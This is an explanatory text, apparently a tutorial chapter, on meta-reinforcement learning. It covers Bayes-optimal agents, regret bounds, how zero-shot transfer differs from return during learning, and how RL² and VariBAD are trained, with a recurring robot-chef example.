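In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared meta-trained agents with optimal ones on four bandit problems with two machines each and ten problems of predicting the next item in a sequence. They chose these problems because the optimal solution can be computed. The agents were recurrent networks with their weights frozen at test time, and each lifetime was 20 steps. For the bandits, they measured the difference in total reward between the network and the optimal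 agent, averaged over 500 lifetimes. Across ten training runs per problem, the networks were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agents, and runs that differed early in training converged on the same behaviour.

They also asked whether the networks compute the same way as the optimal agent. To test this, they trained a second network to translate the memory state of one agent into that of the other, and checked whether the translated state produced the same output. Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent worked well, but the opposite direction sometimes failed, probably because the networks remember more than they need to. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the optimal agent in the same state, since only the counts matter, but may leave the network in two different ones.

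The evidence on behaviour is stronger than the evidence on internal structure, because untrained networks also did well on part of the translation test. Their random dynamics tend to give every history its own memory state, which gives a translator plenty of information to use. Mikulik and colleagues also limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it.

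Training doesn't always find the best strategy, even with two slot machines. Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks and found that, overall, the amount of exploration followed the theory, including the sharp boundary between learning and not learning. They then trained 1,000 networks on tasks near that boundary where exploring is optimal. Some networks explored and learned, while the others never tried the risky machine. Near the boundary, both strategies are local optima of expected reward, and a network's random starting weights determine which one it reaches. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

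VariBAD trains a network to approximate the belief. On the 5 by 5 grid, averaged over 20 training runs, it matched the oracle from the third episode, one episode later than the ideal search. Nobody can compute the optimum for larger problems, so researchers can only compare agents with the oracle and with each other.

### Best on average

"Optimal" here means the highest average return on one particular task distribution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out two things this definition leaves out. The first is risk. In the jar example with eight dinners, trying a jar gives either 8 points or 2 with equal probability, while sticking with the plain dinner guarantees 4.8. The Bayes-optimal robot takes the gamble for an average gain of 0.2 points, but many households would prefer the guaranteed 4.8.

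The other is ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A Bayes-optimal agent treats an unfamiliar situation as if its prior still applied. If the left-hand jar was the good one in nine out of ten training kitchens, the robot will act on those odds even in a kitchen unlike any it trained in. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and tests them on classic decision-making experiments.

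### Best in the worst case

Mutti and Tamar instead use worst-case regret, a frequentist target that treats the task as fixed but unknown and doesn't depend on p(M). The two targets are still related. If there are M equally likely tasks, the Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average regret of any algorithm, and its regret on any one task is at most M times that average. Its worst-case regret is therefore at most M times that of any other algorithm.

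Regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, H, depends on two assumptions. The first, separation, is that any two tasks have some state and action where their next-state probabilities differ by at least λ in total. The second is that, with the right policy, the agent can reach every state within half an episode on average.

The algorithm that Mutti and Tamar analyse comes from *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), which studies robots that train in many randomly varied simulators before operating in the real world. The algorithm draws two candidate tasks, visits the state and action where they differ most until it has enough data, and discards the less likely one. It repeats this until one candidate is left, then follows the best policy for that task. With M tasks this takes M−1 eliminations. In each, the agent may have to try every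 remaining candidate's route to the test location, because it doesn't yet know which route works, so M² appears in the first bound below.

Mutti and Tamar then show that more structure among the tasks makes the current task easier to identify. In the table, T is the number of steps in an episode, and each bound omits constants and a further logarithmic factor.

| Assumption | In the kitchen | Regret grows no faster than |
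|---|---|---|
| Separation only | Some cabinet tells any two kitchens apart | T·M²·log(MH)/λ⁴ |
| C clusters of at most N tasks | Kitchens come in recognisable styles | T·(C²+N²)·log(NH)/λ⁴ |
| Tree of depth d | Each check rules out a fixed share of the remaining kitchens | T·d·log(dH)/λ⁴ |
| I revealing policies | A few set tours pass every telltale spot | T·I·log(MH)/λ⁴ |

With 100 tasks, M² is 10,000. Grouping the tasks into five clusters of 20 reduces this factor to 425, and a tree that halves the candidates at each step reduces it to about 7.

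Under separation alone, no algorithm can do much better than the first row. Mutti and Tamar prove a lower bound proportional to T·M·log(H)/λ, so regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks. Their proof builds a set of tasks in which the high-reward actions give almost no information about the task and the informative actions earn less reward. An agent that takes only high-reward actions never finds out which task it is in, and its regret grows with the square root of H, so it does better to give up some reward to identify the task first.

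These results show how difficulty scales, but they are of little use for the short lifetimes common in meta-reinforcement learning. With ten tasks and λ=0.5, the first bound is about 1,600·T·log(10H), ignoring constants. Since no agent can lose more than T points in an episode, the bound guarantees nothing until H is close to 20,000 episodes. An algorithm that always identifies the task does so even when too little time is left to benefit, which the Bayes-optimal policy avoids. According to Mutti and Tamar, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* connects the two approaches, because its bound of order M²·log(MH) under separation applies to the Bayes-optimal policy itself, in a setting without episodes.

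### Theory since 2025

For bandits, the price of identification is now much clearer. Mutti, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits*, treat finding the task as a classification problem. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the test that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, and then follows the best policy for the task that survives. Its worst-case regret is of order

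$$\frac{C_\lambda\,\log^2(MH)}{\lambda^{2}}$$

where λ again measures how different the tasks are, and C measures how hard they are to sort. C can be as large as M, but well-designed tests often bring it down to about log M. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the factor C/λ² is unavoidable in the worst case. Without separation, prior knowledge can't improve on regret of order √(MH), even with only two bandits.

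Mutti and colleagues put the tests into a decision tree that a person can read, like the flowcharts doctors use for diagnosis. In simulations with 40 possible bandits of 40 arms each, the tree identified the right bandit in fewer than 1,000 pulls on average. A version of posterior sampling given the same set of bandits did about as well overall. An optimistic strategy, which favours the arm that could plausibly be best, did badly when the good arms and the informative arms were different, because it kept pulling nearly optimal arms from which it learned nothing. Extending the method to full MDPs remains an open problem.

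Most of this theory assumes that meta-training has already produced an accurate prior over tasks. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) instead studies a posterior-sampling agent that learns its prior from a sequence of tasks, and compares it with an oracle that knows the true prior but still has to learn each task. The bound on the agent's extra loss on the k-th task shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so a wrong initial prior matters less as the agent sees more tasks.

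Safety needs to be measured separately from reward. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) measures regret on a safety constraint as well as regret on reward. The safety regret adds up only violations, so a robot that poisons someone can't make up for it by being extra careful later. One version of the method keeps both kinds of regret growing more slowly than the number of test episodes, though it doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

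## How does this differ from zero-shot transfer?

Regret bounds describe agents that stay on one task long enough to identify it. Many people who train agents in simulators have a simpler concern, whether a policy that works in the training environments will also work in a new one. We could test this by training a robot chef in 200 kitchens, then scoring one dinner in each of many kitchens it has never seen. This is a test of zero-shot transfer, also called zero-shot generalisation.

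Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the setting by what it rules out, namely any additional training in the test environments and any data from them. They use "context" for whatever makes one environment differ from another, such as a random seed, a coefficient of friction or a floor plan. The context stays the same throughout an episode. The researcher picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and the policy's score is its average return over a single episode in a test context:

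$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{test}}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\,\big|\,\pi,c\big]\Big]$$

Here c is a context from the test set and G(τ) is the return of the episode. Papers often also report the generalisation gap, the average return in the training contexts minus the average return in the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues advise against relying on the gap alone, because a random policy has a gap of about zero.

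They give two practical reasons for caring about this score. Reinforcement learning is often too slow or too dangerous to run in the real world, so a policy has to be reasonably good when it is deployed. In high-stakes uses, people may also want to verify or audit a policy before deploying it, and they would have to repeat that expensive work every time the policy changed.

### Training on 200 levels and testing on all of them

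*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games that is a standard test of this kind. A program generates each level from a random seed, which determines the layout, the graphics and the placement of objects. In Maze, for example, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze that ranges from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In the usual easy version of Procgen, the agent trains on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps, and researchers then test it on levels from the full range.

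Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and that closing the gap between training and test performance could take as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as researchers do with Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test on random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

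Results on Heist, a maze game with locks and keys, show why we need a random-play score as well as the training and test scores. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with random play on the same levels. After 8 million training steps, the agents averaged 2.88 on unseen levels, while random play averaged 3.15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, about twice what random play earned there, but the score on unseen levels didn't change.

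A Procgen score can therefore show whether an agent has learned to play a game or has memorised particular levels, but it is a much weaker test of whether the agent can learn from its own mistakes. Each episode is a single level, and an agent that fails gets no second attempt at it. Cobbe and colleagues also designed the default games to need little or no memory, and found that policies with and without a recurrent memory scored about the same.

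### The two scores side by side

The kitchens that suit a test of return during learning would be a poor test of zero-shot transfer. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a benchmark for generalisation should have at least one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Changing the colour of the cabinets satisfies this rule, but moving the pot to a different cabinet breaks it unless the robot can see where the pot is or is told.

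Benchmarks for zero-shot transfer mostly vary things the agent can see. Of 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 76% vary starting states or layouts and 53% vary appearance, while only about a third vary rewards or dynamics. They add that when the reward varies, designers often need to give the policy some indication of the goal. In the gridworld of Zintgraf and colleagues, by contrast, the goal is hidden and the agent's task is to find it.

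| | Zero-shot transfer | Return during learning |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between tasks | Mostly layout and appearance, with the goal visible or stated | Often the reward or the dynamics, which the agent has to discover |
| What the agent may use at test time | Its trained policy and what it observes in the current episode | The same, plus its memory of earlier episodes on the task |
| What earns a high score | A good single episode in each new environment | A good total over the whole lifetime, first episode included |
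| Typical failure | High scores on training levels and low scores on new ones | Repeating a mistake in later episodes, or paying for information that never pays off |

### Why a fixed policy fails when facts are hidden

Irpan and Song give the example of simulated robots whose observations contain only the position and velocity of each joint. If the designer changes the gravity or the friction, a single observation does not show the change. The best action may differ between low and high gravity, but a policy that uses only the current observation has to act the same way in both.

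Suppose a robot has to slide a pot onto a burner. Half of the kitchens have a smooth worktop, where this takes a push of 2 units, and half have a rough one, where it takes 6, but the two worktops look identical. A policy that always pushes with 2 works in half of the kitchens. A policy that always pushes with 4 works in none of them, because it overshoots on the smooth worktop and falls short on the rough one. A robot that remembers its last push can start with 2 and push harder if the pot barely moves.

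A fixed policy is sometimes good enough. If any push between 1 and 7 units landed the pot on the burner, a push of 4 would work on every worktop, and the robot would gain nothing by identifying which one it had. Irpan and Song accept that a robust policy of this kind may suffice in practice, even though it won't be the best policy in each environment.

A robot without memory can do no better at finding the hidden pot than to open a random cabinet, close it if it is empty, and pick at random again. Because it may reopen empty cabinets, it needs four openings on average and earns 6 points per dinner, compared with 7.5 for a robot that remembers which cabinets it has tried. A robot without memory that always opens the same cabinet does even worse, because it never finds the pot in three homes out of four.

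More training doesn't remove the robot's need to search for the pot. Even after a million kitchens, it has only learned that the pot is equally likely to be in any of four cabinets.

### Three uses of "zero-shot"

Beck's use of "zero-shot" for the K=0 setting conflicts with Kirk and colleagues' definition. An agent that improves steadily over ten scored episodes is a zero-shot learner in Beck's sense. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, it breaks the zero-shot assumption because it gets several episodes in the test environment. They say most work on meta-reinforcement learning breaks the assumption for the same reason.

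Two papers on hypernetworks, which are neural networks that produce the weights of other neural networks, appeared a month apart in 2022 and used "zero-shot" differently. *Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* applies the term to recurrent networks that adapt to a task from experience. In *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues give a hypernetwork the parameters of the new task, and it generates a near-optimal policy directly, so the agent doesn't need to learn about the task from experience.

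"Zero-shot RL" has a third meaning. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) uses it for algorithms that take interaction data from an environment and can then recover the best policy for any reward function in that environment, so only the reward is new.

Checking whether the agent's memory carries over between scored episodes usually helps to tell Beck's sense from the transfer sense. Memory that clears at every reset suggests the transfer sense.

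### Adapting within a single episode

The distinction is less clear when a zero-shot agent has a memory. Kirk and colleagues define the policy as a function of the whole history of the episode and state that it may adapt to the test environment during that episode if this improves its return. It can't adapt over several episodes, because the objective covers only one.

This makes zero-shot transfer a special case of the formula for return during learning. If we set the lifetime to a single episode (H=1) with no free exploration (K=0), Beck and colleagues' objective becomes the average return of one episode on a new task, which is Kirk and colleagues' objective apart from the choice of test tasks. The table shows what the shorter lifetime leaves out in the kitchen with four cabinets.

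| Robot | One dinner | Five dinners |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, opens cabinets at random | 6 | 30 |
| Memory that empties every night | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Memory that lasts the whole lifetime | 7.5 | 43.5 |
| Oracle | 9 | 45 |

The one-dinner score rewards a careful search, but it gives the same score to a robot that goes straight to the pot on the second evening and one that starts searching again. It also weakens the incentive to explore. With a single dinner, a robot should never touch the two unlabelled jars.

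Kirk and colleagues include several meta-reinforcement learning methods in their survey. They list RL² and VariBAD among the methods for fast adaptation, and note that RL² can often adapt and do well within one episode, even though its memory is designed to last for several.

The rule also depends on what the designer calls an episode. Beck and colleagues note that a whole lifetime on a hidden task is equivalent to one long episode of a larger problem, with the resets as events inside it. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team uses "episode" in this sense, so an agent could satisfy a "one episode" rule while making many attempts at the same task. How long the agent has to use what it learns matters more than what is called an episode.

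### How limited training hides information

So far the hidden facts have been part of the task, as with the pot or the friction. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that even when an agent sees everything in a task, facts can be hidden from it because it trained on too few examples.

They describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are, or it can walk around and peek through the windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the robot to rely on the map, because it can learn to read every training map perfectly. In new zoos, it will misread some of the maps. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking is the better strategy, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

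The map contains all the information, but the robot can't read it reliably. Training on enough zoos would fix this and remove the uncertainty. This is the main difference from the four cabinets, where the robot has to search no matter how much it has trained.

#### Guessing until right

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which an agent sees a small picture of a garment and names its type. A correct answer ends the episode. After a wrong answer, the agent loses 1 point and tries again with the same picture, for up to 20 steps. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on new pictures. When its first answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer at every later step.

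Training didn't teach the agent to do anything else, because its first answer on the training pictures was correct. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked down its list of labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but both variants did better on new pictures.

To work out the size of the effect for one picture, suppose the agent assigns accurate probabilities of 50% to shirt, 30% to coat and 20% to pullover.

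- Always answering "shirt" is right half the time and loses 20 points the other half, an average loss of 10.
- Trying shirt, then coat, then pullover loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 points on average.
- An agent without memory does best by answering at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs. That comes to about 42%, 32% and 26%, and it loses about 1.9 points on average.

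If the agent had only one guess, "shirt" would be the best answer. Ordinary image classification allows one guess, so its methods can ignore this problem. Once the agent can act again after a failure, it should use the failure as evidence.

#### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues state the argument in general using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. The agent's evidence D is everything it experienced in the training levels, and many environments M could be consistent with D. In the clothing game, each M is a different rule for matching pictures to labels, and all the rules agree on the training pictures.

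Each episode of the epistemic POMDP then works as follows. ("Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.)

1. Draw one environment M from the belief P(M | D).
2. Let the agent act in M until the episode ends, without revealing which M it is.

If the prior behind the belief is right, a policy's expected return in a new situation equals its return in this POMDP:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

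The objective for zero-shot transfer has the same form as the objective for meta-reinforcement learning, with the agent's belief after training in place of the task distribution. The best policy for generalisation is therefore Bayes-optimal under that belief. It generally uses the history of the episode, which is evidence about which MDP the agent is in. The best policy without memory may have to choose some actions at random.

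Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that ignores this uncertainty can be optimal in 99% of the possible environments and still do worse than acting randomly, if its mistakes in the other 1% are bad enough. They also prove that the best policy may choose an action that is optimal in none of the environments. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and another gives −2, and the agent can't tell which is which. Pressing either gives −0.5 on average, so an agent without memory should press neither. Similarly, the robot with the unlabelled jars may do best to serve the plain dinner.

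Unlike in the usual Bayesian work on exploration, the test lasts only one episode. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this makes methods such as posterior sampling, which give up reward early to do well eventually, less suitable than policies that exploit sooner.

### Does it help on new levels?

Nobody can compute the exact belief for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues built an approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for straying from their combination. At test time the combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. It therefore spreads its choices over more actions when the four disagree.

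With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher on unseen levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. These results support allowing for uncertainty. They are weaker evidence for adaptation, because LEEP's policies have no memory and handle uncertainty by acting more randomly.

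*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) replaced the random actions with a policy trained to visit as many different states as possible, ignoring the game's reward. This behaviour carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. After training on 200 Maze levels, the exploring policy had a generalisation gap of 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for a policy trained on reward, probably because the reward leads to one specific route per maze, which an agent can memorise.

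Their method, ExpGen, also trains a group of reward-seeking policies. When the group agrees on an action, the agent takes it. When the group disagrees, the agent follows the exploring policy until the group agrees again. On unseen Maze levels, ExpGen succeeded 83% of the time, against 66% for the previous best method. Much of the gain came from exploring at test time, even though the literature calls this kind of test zero-shot.

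Memory alone doesn't produce this kind of generalisation. Zisselman and colleagues also trained a recurrent agent on 128 mazes with the walls and cheese hidden from view. An agent can solve such mazes by bumping into walls until it recognises which of the 128 it is in, then following the route it remembers. The agent reached the cheese in 85% of the training mazes, but in new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. This strategy makes sense if the 128 mazes are the whole task distribution, but it doesn't help in any other maze. Meta-trained agents face the same risk when they train on too few tasks.

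The way researchers pick actions from a trained network also affects how much exploration a zero-shot score includes. The network gives each action a probability, and researchers can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. In the game Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that always taking the most likely action may make an agent repeat a failing sequence that random play would eventually escape. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly, but it rules out one alternative, that the probability of one good move was split across several equivalent buttons.

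Sampling actions doesn't always score higher than taking the most likely one, which did better in all six FruitBot runs. But Keshari checked the code of eleven earlier Procgen projects that tested on unseen levels and found that all of them sampled their standard agents' actions, nine without an explicit choice at the point of evaluation. Accidental exploration may therefore have contributed to many published zero-shot scores.

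### Robots that work out the physics

A simulator never matches the real world exactly, so engineers often vary its physics randomly during training, hoping the real world falls within the range. They then move the policy to a real robot with no further training. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a typical case of zero-shot generalisation.

Irpan and Song describe a 2018 experiment by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues that combined such randomised physics with a recurrent policy. Peng's team found that the policy's memory came to encode the physical parameters of its environment, although the policy did not receive them at each step. Engineers call this online system identification, which means estimating how a machine and its surroundings behave while the machine is running.

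In the sliding pot example, such a robot would use its first push as a measurement. Its weights wouldn't change, so it is a zero-shot policy in the transfer sense, but it also adapts in context. Its training resembled meta-training with K=0 and one episode per task, because a clumsy first push in simulation lowered the return. The finding is limited because a network can store a quantity in its memory without using it. Ghosh and colleagues cite the same experiment, along with a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, as cases their argument may help explain.

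Some robots identify the physics in a separate step. Irpan and Song describe a 2017 method by Yu and colleagues that trains a policy with the true physical parameters as an input. A second model learns to estimate those parameters from recent states and actions, and at test time its estimates replace the true values. Kirk and colleagues describe RMA, a later method that works similarly but learns its own summary of the physics instead of predicting named quantities.

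When a robot adapts through memory, its weights don't change after deployment, so an auditor can check them once. But its behaviour depends on what has happened to it, so the audit has to cover many possible histories as well as many possible situations.

### Known labels and fine-tuning

Multi-task reinforcement learning also trains one agent on many tasks, but the agent receives an accurate description of the task. A robot told where the pot is doesn't have to search for it, so it is like the oracle. Beck and colleagues call this an easier version of meta-reinforcement learning. They describe its generalisation to new tasks as always zero-shot, in the transfer sense, because the agent uses no data from the new task.

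How well zero-shot transfer works depends on the task description. If the label says "third cabinet from the left", the robot may cope with a kitchen it has never seen. If the label is just "kitchen 37", and training covered only kitchens 1 to 36, the label is no help. Beck and colleagues note that an agent that gathers its own information may still succeed in that case. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' approach benefits from an informative description but also requires one, because their network needs parameters that describe how the new task works.

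Unlike zero-shot transfer, fine-tuning continues training in the new environment. This changes the weights, so Kirk and colleagues exclude it from zero-shot generalisation. Fine-tuning can still be scored on return during learning by adding up the reward from the first fine-tuning episode onwards. If a paper reports only the performance after fine-tuning, the score includes no penalty for the number of episodes used.

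## How are agents trained to do well from the first step?

Fine-tuning usually takes more data than the first few episodes provide, so agents that earn high return during learning mostly adapt through memory instead. Most later designs build on either RL² or VariBAD. An RL² agent learns from reward alone what to keep in its memory. A VariBAD agent learns to maintain an explicit belief about the task by predicting what it will observe, and its policy acts on that belief.

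### A memory trained on reward

Duan and colleagues built RL² from a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network whose memory is a list of 256 numbers that it rewrites at every step. This list is the hidden state. One round of meta-training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from p(M), and start each one with a blank hidden state.
2. At every step, feed in the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that shows whether the episode has just ended. The network updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each action.
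3. When an episode ends, reset the environment but keep the hidden state.
4. When the lifetime ends, adjust the weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. Then discard the hidden states and draw new tasks.

Step 4 is ordinary reinforcement learning. In simplified form, it moves the weights θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big(\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}-V(h_t)\Big)\Big]$$

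where $h_t$ is the hidden state and $V(h_t)$ is a second network's prediction of the reward still to come. Duan and colleagues used an algorithm called TRPO, which also limits how far each update can change the policy.

The inner sum continues past every reset to the end of the lifetime. Suppose a half-trained robot chef usually earns 7.5 points per dinner because it starts its search over each evening. One evening it happens to go straight to the cabinet where it found the pot the night before, and earns 9. The extra 1.5 points make that action more likely whenever the hidden state is similar. The hidden state also depends on the weights, so the update changes what the network stores in memory on the first evening too. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that the need to explore is implicit, since the agent has to learn the task quickly to earn more in later episodes.

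### What RL² achieved in 2016

Duan and colleagues compared the trained network on slot machines with algorithms designed for such problems. UCB1 adds a bonus to the average reward of each machine, larger for those it has rarely pulled, and picks the machine with the highest total. Thompson sampling is posterior sampling with a new guess before every pull. The Gittins index gives the best action when pulls continue forever and future rewards are discounted, although the researchers had to approximate it. They gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins index the true task distribution, and tuned every method that had adjustable settings separately for each row of the table. The scores are total reward, averaged over 1,000 problems.

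| Machines | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can score higher than the Gittins index because these lifetimes end after a fixed number of pulls, and the index is designed for lifetimes that don't. But with 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL²'s gain over random play was only 88% of the index's.

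To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index. The imitator matched the index on new problems, so the network could represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found. They concluded that the outer loop was the bottleneck. The discount may have contributed, although they don't test this. With their γ of 0.99, a reward 100 pulls away gets 37% of its full weight and a reward 500 pulls away gets less than 1%, so exploration whose benefits come late in a long lifetime earns little credit.

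Duan and colleagues found the same pattern in small random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. With lifetimes of 10 episodes, RL² averaged 156.2 points, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method and 138.1 for posterior sampling. With 100 episodes, it averaged 1,913.7, behind posterior sampling at 1,939.5 and an optimistic variant of posterior sampling at 1,973.9. Ten episodes give the agent only 100 steps to learn about 50 combinations of state and action. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² does better with so little data because it learns to start exploiting sooner.

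RL² also learned to find a target in small mazes, using only first-person images, with two episodes in each maze. In new mazes, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again, and results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights.

### An explicit belief about the task

The hidden state in RL² has to serve as the agent's belief, but training doesn't require it to resemble one. VariBAD, by Zintgraf and colleagues, learns the belief directly. An exact belief would cover every possible reward and transition function, which may take millions of numbers to describe. VariBAD assumes that a short vector m captures whatever differs between tasks and that all tasks share the rest. In the gridworld with the hidden goal, m had five entries.

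VariBAD has three parts:

- The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the agent's experience so far, $\tau_{:t}$, and outputs a distribution over m, written $q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})$. This is a normal distribution, so a mean and a variance for each entry of m describe it fully.
- The decoder takes a value of m, a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward.
- The policy takes the current state together with the means and variances, and chooses an action.

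The policy needs the variances because two agents with the same best guess may need to act differently. For example, the robot that has to slide a pot onto a burner doesn't know how rough the worktop is. If it estimates that the pot needs a push of 4 units, give or take 0.1, it should push with 4. If its estimate is 4, give or take 2, it may do better to push gently first and see how far the pot moves. A posterior-sampling agent's policy receives only a single value drawn from the agent's belief, so it can't distinguish these cases.

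### The training objective

Zintgraf and colleagues train all three parts to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta,\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\Big[\mathcal{J}(\psi,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{H^+}\mathrm{ELBO}_t(\phi,\theta)\Big]$$

Here φ, θ and ψ are the weights of the encoder, decoder and policy. $\mathcal{J}$ is the return during learning, $H^+$ is the number of steps in the lifetime, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term scores the belief at every step:

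$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+}\mid m)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big)\Big]$$

ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound", because the expression is never larger than the log-probability the model gives to what happened. Its first part rewards accurate predictions. The KL part measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, and penalises movement that doesn't improve the predictions. Before the first step, the belief is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

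The encoder receives only the past, $\tau_{:t}$, but the decoder is trained to predict the whole lifetime, $\tau_{:H^+}$. This is possible because training uses recorded lifetimes, which include the future. The decoder also receives the recorded actions, so it predicts what the environment will do, not what the agent will do.

Suppose the robot has opened two of the four cabinets and found both empty. If the decoder had to reproduce only the past, the encoder could score perfectly by recording "first two empty". For the decoder to predict what happens when the robot opens the third cabinet, the encoder has to represent that the pot is in one of the remaining two. The average log-probability is also higher when the prediction reflects the real uncertainty. Predicting 50% for each remaining cabinet scores −0.69 whichever one holds the pot. Predicting 90% for one of them scores −0.11 when right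 and −2.30 when wrong, for an average of −1.20.

Zintgraf and colleagues drop the decoder at test time because it is there to train the encoder, and the policy never uses its predictions. The agent doesn't need to plan with a model of the environment either, because the policy learned during meta-training how to act on each belief. They suggest that later versions could keep the decoder for planning, or use its prediction errors to detect unfamiliar tasks.

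### Keeping the policy's gradient out of the encoder

The objective allows both terms to change the encoder, but Zintgraf and colleagues found that they usually didn't need the reward term for this. In their experiments, they trained the encoder on prediction errors alone, which made training faster and removed the need to tune λ. It also let them train the encoder on a large store of older experience, while the policy learned only from recent data.

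In *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Soufi Enayati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) give three reasons for this separation. A belief shaped by the policy's gradient may reflect what is useful to the current policy rather than the task itself. It may also stop being a well-calibrated distribution. Policy gradients are also noisy, and would keep changing the belief while the policy learns to use it.

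CRAFT goes further and removes the agent's actions from the encoder's input, leaving only states and rewards. The encoder could then learn from demonstrations that don't record actions. This relies on the change in state revealing what the agent did, which is reasonable for a robot arm but not for slot machines. Their state never changes, so the rewards alone would not identify which machine had paid out.

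### Does the explicit belief help?

If we remove the decoder and the prediction term from VariBAD and train the encoder on reward instead, we get something close to RL². The prediction term can help because reward is sparse and noisy, while every step gives the encoder something to predict. But the encoder then also has to predict things that don't matter for reward, such as the pattern on the kitchen tiles, and the policy has to sort out what is useful. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that task-inference methods, which train the agent to identify its task, fail when the representation learned in meta-training can't describe a new task.

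*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for training agents to predict. It compares RL² with an agent that is identical except for decoders that predict the next observation and reward, using small problems whose optimal behaviour can be computed. On ordinary slot machines, both agents came close to the optimum, but the predicting agent's memory was closer to the true belief on the translation test that Mikulik and colleagues used.

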